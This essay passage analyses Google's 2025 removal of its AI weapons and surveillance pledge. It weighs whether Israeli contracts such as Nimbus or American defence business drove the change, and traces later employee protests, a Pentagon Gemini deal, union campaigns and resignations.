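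Lilly Irani, a former Google employee who teaches at the University of California at San Diego, told Tiku and De Vynck that none of this was new. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had been warning for years that China might overtake the United States in AI. Irani said that Google had also promised in 2018 to respect international law, and that the American state had "routinely broken" those limits. Human Rights Watch feared a "race to the bottom". Both objections raise the same problem, that a particular use of AI is not necessarily acceptable just because the customer is a democracy. The 2018 pledge had applied to every customer, democratic or not.

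The last reason was that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". Amnesty International's *Global* (2025), a statement by its researcher Matt Mahmoudi, listed what this might include: mass surveillance, software that generates targets, and drones for "signature strikes", which are attacks on people picked out by their behaviour rather than their identity. Amnesty wanted Google to restore its commitments and governments to pass binding rules. It called the old policy a "ban", which is too broad for the surveillance promise, but it fairly described what Google's own principles would now permit.

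The 2018 principles already allowed Google to cooperate on national security, so such cooperation alone did not require the revision. When Hassabis explained to Axios where Google could help, he spoke of defences against cyber and biological attacks that use AI. The old principles did not prohibit either kind of defence. He gave no example of a worthwhile project that the pledge had prevented.

Hassabis also said that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, and that "our values and our intent has not changed". Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, had once signed a letter against using machine learning in such weapons. Two of Google's most senior AI leaders had thus publicly opposed something the company's principles no longer ruled out. Hassabis relied instead on having "the right committees" and the right people in senior positions. This may work as long as those people stay and get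 their way, but outsiders can't check whether it does. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher who fought Google's later AI deal with the Pentagon from inside the company, objects in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* to building such a powerful technology "on personal trust".

The old text was useful to employees even if Google applied it loosely. Human Rights Watch could not tell how far the company had followed its principles, but said workers "were at least able to cite them" when they objected to a project. A worker who objects to a weapons contract today has to argue that its benefits do not substantially outweigh its risks, and management makes that judgement.

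### The case for the revision from outside Google

Two days after the revision, Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain and left Google before the Maven protests, told a conference for military veterans in San Francisco that he was "very glad" the company had changed its stance. According to Kowatek's repost of *Andrew Ng is 'very glad' Google dropped its AI weapons pledge*, a TechCrunch article from February 2025, he could not see how an American company could refuse to help American soldiers who were willing to "shed blood" for their country. He also argued that American AI safety depended on competing with China, and expected AI drones to "completely revolutionize the battlefield".

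Ng's argument about soldiers is strong against a company that sells to a country's public but will not arm the people who defend it. It applies less well to Google, which had never ruled out helping the military in other ways. The argument also rests on what an American company owes American troops. Justifying AI sales to a foreign army would require a further argument, about alliances or the justice of that army's cause, and Ng did not make one.

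The Batch, Ng's newsletter, argued more broadly that democracies have a right to defend themselves and that refusing to engage with military AI "doesn't make the risks go away". While Google stayed out of weapons work, defence contractors such as Anduril and Palantir took it on, so on this view Google's abstention changed who supplied the technology but did little to reduce the supply. That is a good answer to anyone who thought the pledge would keep AI out of war, but it doesn't address the objection of employees who did not want to build weapons themselves. The newsletter also mentioned a "massive business opportunity in military AI", a motive missing from Google's own account.

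By early 2025 the pledge made Google look unusual among its competitors. Microsoft and Amazon had long worked with the Pentagon. In late 2024 OpenAI agreed to develop technology for it with the arms maker Anduril, and Anthropic joined with Palantir to offer its models to American defence and intelligence agencies. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who had worked on emerging technologies for the Pentagon, told Tiku and De Vynck that it "makes sense" for Google to update its policy "to reflect the new reality". Competitors' military work is probably the best short explanation for the revision's timing, though it is not much of a reason to approve of the change.

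### What Google told its staff and the senators' questions

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, came closer than the blog post to explaining why Google deleted the prohibitions. At a staff meeting on 12 February, he said that strict prohibitions fitted badly with "more nuanced conversations". A strict prohibition does end discussion before anyone weighs harms and benefits, and Google may well have turned down defensible work because of one. But a critic can reply that the prohibitions were meant to end certain discussions early.

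Many people suspected a political motive. Donald Trump had returned to office two weeks before the revision. Google had donated a million dollars to his inauguration, and Pichai had a prominent seat at the ceremony. Alex Krasov, a Google spokesperson, said the change long predated Trump's return. This is plausible, given what Google's competitors had done in 2024. But even if the work began earlier, Google could still have chosen a politically convenient week to publish the revision.

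On 19 February three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, wrote to Pichai. In their letter, released by Senator Markey's office (2025), they complained that the new language gave no guidance on "the types of technology Google will or will not develop". They overlooked the blog post's sentences on international law and bespoke work, but their complaint stands because neither sentence names a technology that Google will refuse to develop. The senators asked why Google had deleted the old pledge, and whether it was already developing weapons or surveillance tools that the pledge would have excluded. They also wanted Google to commit to consulting workers, experts and affected communities before any project that conflicted with the 2018 principles. They asked for a reply by 7 March, but Google does not appear to have published one.

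The blog post, Hassabis's remarks in Paris and the statements by Walker and Krasov do not cite Israel as a reason for the revision. Manyika and Hassabis named no government customers, so the omission is weak evidence about whether Israeli contracts influenced the revision.

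## How employees and reporters tied the revision to Israel, and what followed

Google's critics made the connection to Israel themselves, but many of the first reactions were about the US government. *Google employees respond after company drops its promise on AI weapons* (Langley, 2025), published by Business Insider, describes three posts on Memegen, Google's internal message board. One showed Pichai searching for "how to become weapons contractor?" Another borrowed a comedy sketch about a Nazi soldier who asks, "Are we the baddies?" In the third, a television character wonders why Google would drop its red line, sees reports of its growing work for customers such as the Pentagon, and concludes, "Oh, that's why." The posts were among the day's most popular, but only a handful of Google's more than 180,000 employees had posted them. None of the three mentions Israel in Langley's descriptions.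 Google referred Langley to its blog post.

Fortune ran a report by the news agency AFP under a headline about the first weeks of the Trump presidency. EPIC, an American privacy group, referred to Project Maven in its statement *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). WIRED's article on the day of the revision discussed Google's remaining usage rules alongside Nimbus, and other press reports listed Nimbus and Maven as contracts that employees thought had violated the old principles. The Guardian reported that employees submitted 93 questions about the deletion at the staff meeting on 12 February, and that No Tech for Apartheid had coordinated some of them.

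The day before, No Tech for Apartheid had published a "worker call to action", *Google Goes Mask-Off* (2025). The group said it had warned for years that contracts like Nimbus "would shift Google's internal policies", and that the revision had now cemented the shift. It called the war in Gaza "a brazen Google Cloud sales demo" that gave Google a case study to show other armies, and demanded an end to Nimbus.

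Most of the evidence in the statement concerns the United States. The group wrote that the Department of Defense accounts for 90% of the value of government contracts involving AI. It also pointed to Google's retreat from its diversity programmes the same week, which Fiona Cicconi, the head of personnel, had reportedly told staff was meant to protect government contracts from "risk". So even the campaign most focused on Israel gave American military money as the main motive, and argued that Google had learned in Israel that it could supply an army at war with few consequences. Executives may have reasoned this way, but the group offered no evidence that they did. It also wrote that the Israeli military had "openly celebrated the indispensable role" of Google's AI, but the officials it probably had in mind had mostly praised commercial clouds in general.

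These reactions mix three claims that need different evidence: that Google's Israeli work had already broken the pledge, that the Israeli contracts caused Google to remove it, and that the removal left staff without a standard for challenging the work.

### Whether the Israeli work had already broken the pledge

DeepMind staff made this accusation in their 2024 letter. According to The Verge's August 2024 article, *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*, the letter cited news reports that Israel was using AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza and that Israeli arms firms had to use Google's or Amazon's cloud. Those reports gave employees good reason to ask questions but did not show what part, if any, Google's AI played.

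Some later accounts claim more than the evidence supports. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) says that Israel's Defense Ministry has used the AI tools in Nimbus to identify and surveil Palestinians. The reported use of Google's face recognition in Gaza involved Google Photos, not Nimbus. The Washington Post documents and the CloudEx complaint come closer to proving the claim because they concern Google staff helping Israeli military users, but neither establishes what those users did with the AI.

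León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, told The Intercept that a court would ask whether Google "knew or should have known" that its software was helping someone commit atrocities. Google's risk assessments from 2021 would count against it under that test. They matter less under the pledge's exclusions on weapons and international law, which depended mainly on a technology's purpose.

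The exclusion on overall harm is the exception, because it required Google to judge a risk, and a judgement from 2021 could go out of date. Andreas Schüller of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights made a similar point about legal liability, telling The Intercept that a company has to react when the risk of misuse grows. Google does not appear to have published any reassessment of Nimbus made after October 2023. If it never made one, then on any fair reading it broke its promise on overall harm, whatever the IDF did with Gemini. Outsiders cannot find out whether it did, so the accusation is unproven but far from baseless.

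### Whether Israel caused the revision

The main evidence that Google's Israeli military work prompted the revision is the timing. The Washington Post published its documents on 21 January 2025, and Google dropped the pledge two weeks later. Google may have wanted to stop reporters from quoting the pledge in every new story about its work with the IDF, and to avoid legal liability for a public promise. The CloudEx whistleblower later tried to hold Google legally liable for the pledge, in a complaint that it had misled investors.

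But Google says the change long predated Trump's return to office on 20 January. If so, it also predated the Post's article, though perhaps not the newspaper's request for comment. By then Nimbus had coexisted with the pledge for almost four years, through fifteen months of war, the sit-ins and the firing of about 50 employees. Google did not have to delete the pledge to keep serving the IDF, since its contract reportedly barred it from restricting Israel's access over a change in company policy.

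The claim that Google was already breaking its pledge in Israel is also hard to reconcile with the claim that it dropped the pledge for Israel's sake. If Google was already ignoring the pledge there, it was not losing Israeli business because of it. Removing the pledge for Israel would have made sense only if it was blocking something new, such as AI custom-built for the IDF. No Tech for Apartheid did ask whether Google was about to start making custom AI, but for militaries in general. No reporter has yet described a custom weapons project for Israel.

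The American market provides a stronger commercial motive than the Israeli one. Google expected $525 million from Israel's Defense Ministry, less than 6% of the $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract it won a share of in December 2022, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, though Google must divide the $9 billion with competitors. Google also won its share while the pledge stood, so the pledge had not shut it out of either American or Israeli defence work. But Langley writes that Google's red lines had left it out of military deals that Amazon and Microsoft signed. After the revision, Google's known military business grew mainly in the United States. Its Gemini chatbot powered a new Pentagon AI service in December 2025, and in March 2026 it supplied Gemini agents for the Pentagon's workforce of three million.

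No published document gives Israel as a reason for the revision. This would be stronger evidence against a link if anyone had leaked papers about how Google drafted the new principles, but the leaks so far are about Nimbus and the military's requests. Israel may well have helped to make the pledge an embarrassment, but the evidence does not support a larger role.

### What critics lost with the pledge

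No Tech for Apartheid described the exclusions as a concession that executives had made to the Maven protesters. Employees have since campaigned to restore them, which suggests they found the exclusions useful. They had achieved little on Israel with them, however. The 2024 DeepMind letter cited the AI Principles while the pledge was still in force, and it had no effect.

Staff had also lost influence for reasons that restoring the pledge would not reverse. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Fortune that Google had learned from that episode to restrict internal communication, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. Layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened workers further, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

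The revision more visibly affected an argument with investors. By May 2025 shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, had proposed an independent audit of how the company checked whether customers' use of its products for surveillance, censorship or military purposes contributed to human rights harms in conflict zones. The proposal named Nimbus. The Intercept reported that Alphabet's board recommended voting against it, arguing that the company already had human rights oversight and followed both the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and its own AI Principles.

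Google had rewritten those AI Principles three months earlier. Under the 2018 text, an investor could have asked whether Nimbus involved surveillance that violated international norms. In the new text Google promises oversight and due diligence, so the board was in effect using that promise to refuse an independent check on whether Google kept it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objected that the UN principles require companies to carry out such checks, while Google's own 2021 report had predicted that the company would be unable to. When The Intercept asked about Google's control over Nimbus, a spokesperson repeated word for word a statement from the previous year, before the revision, that ended "Nothing has changed." That was probably still true of Nimbus, which is another reason to doubt that Google revised its principles for Israel's benefit.

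### The Pentagon agreement and the drone contest

On 28 April 2026 Google confirmed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet, for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". Experts told Nolan that this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, added that Google has to remove any technical safeguards that block something lawful the government wants to do.

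More than 580 employees, over 20 of them directors or vice presidents, had written to Pichai the day before to ask him to refuse all classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their warning that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". They argued that Google could be sure of avoiding such harms only by refusing the work, because it would not see how the military used its models. They also wanted Google to disclose its defence contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees, according to Quartz (2026). The letter later reached about a thousand signatures. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the American military and would continue to. According to Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns*, spokesperson Jenn Crider said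 Google was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security.

The 2018 pledge would probably not have prevented this agreement, at least on Google's reading of it, because Google was selling access to Gemini, a general-purpose model, not building a weapon. In an essay for Transformer, Alex Turner, the researcher who fought the deal, compared it with the pledge and with DeepMind's broader 2018 promise to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The deal is harder to reconcile with that promise, because the contract only advises against some uses of such weapons and permits them under "appropriate" oversight. Turner also raised the matter with DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis. Turner writes that Hassabis, who co-wrote the post announcing the revision, has maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles".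 Hassabis may have meant his own convictions, but the published principles did change.

Google has nevertheless turned down some military work since the revision. After advancing in a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software for commanders to direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice, it told the government on 11 February 2026 that it was withdrawing. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". Records that Bloomberg reviewed show that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web.

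If the review was the real reason, Google still refuses some projects that its principles no longer rule out, and Margaret Mitchell's prediction that it would now build technology to kill people directly has not come true in this case. The decision also fits the distinction between bespoke and general-purpose work that Google kept in its February 2025 blog post. But employees cannot later cite a limit that Google will not publicly acknowledge, so it is a poor substitute for a published one. It also would not affect Nimbus, because what Google sells to Israel is, as far as anyone has shown, general-purpose.

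### The union campaign and the resignations

Links to Israel were a motive for DeepMind's union campaign a year before the Pentagon agreement. In April 2025 about 300 London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU) to challenge sales to defence groups with ties to the Israeli government, according to Reuters' *DeepMind UK staff plan to unionise and challenge deals with Israel links* (2025), which summarised a Financial Times report. In May 2026 staff asked Google to recognise both the CWU and Unite. The CWU said 98% of its members at DeepMind had backed the bid. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) lists their demands: an end to the use of Google's AI by the Israeli military and the US Department of Defense, the return of the 2018 commitment on weapons and surveillance, an independent ethics body, and the right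 of individuals to refuse work on moral grounds.

One worker told the Guardian that "our technology helped the IDF" but did not specify how (Carroll, *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise*, 2026). Google first responded that its employees had held no vote to unionise, which was correct if Google meant its whole staff, since only union members had voted. On 20 May, it declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026).

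Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director left in June over the Pentagon contracts. The resignation most relevant to Israel was that of Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, who left on 20 October. She had joined in 2023 and worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. While on maternity leave during the war in Gaza, she came to believe that her employer was complicit in genocide. After returning in August 2025, she asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She told Breese that when she shared news articles about the contract on internal channels, Google deleted those containing the word "genocide" because its rules prohibit "aggressive language".

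The Pentagon agreement convinced Liguori to resign. She stopped working the day after Google announced it, using sick leave and holiday until she formally resigned. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, quotes her fear of technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who had resigned earlier in October, cited American contracts and Google's oversight of them, while Liguori also objected to the Israeli work.

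She also draws a link between the two countries that does not depend on why Google rewrote its principles. She told Breese that accepting Nimbus meant "legitimizing what has been tested in Gaza to become the standard". In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she describes a pattern of companies handing over AI without restrictions and giving up the power to monitor it. The Pentagon did obtain much the same freedom in 2026 that Israel had under Nimbus, but there is no sign that Google used Nimbus as a model. The Pentagon insisted on the phrase about lawful purposes, and OpenAI and xAI, which were not parties to Nimbus, accepted similar terms.

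Google responded to the resignations by telling the BBC that it follows "a consistent process" for public-sector contracts, including compliance with its acceptable use policies and AI Principles, and has safe channels for employees' concerns (BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026). Without the four exclusions, Google could claim that almost any contract it chose to sign complies with its AI Principles.

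Liguori spoke to the press despite a clause in her contract that barred her from ever criticising Google. Other DeepMind employees then checked their contracts and found similar clauses. In early November 2026 a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. This does not help employees who want to object to Nimbus and keep their jobs.
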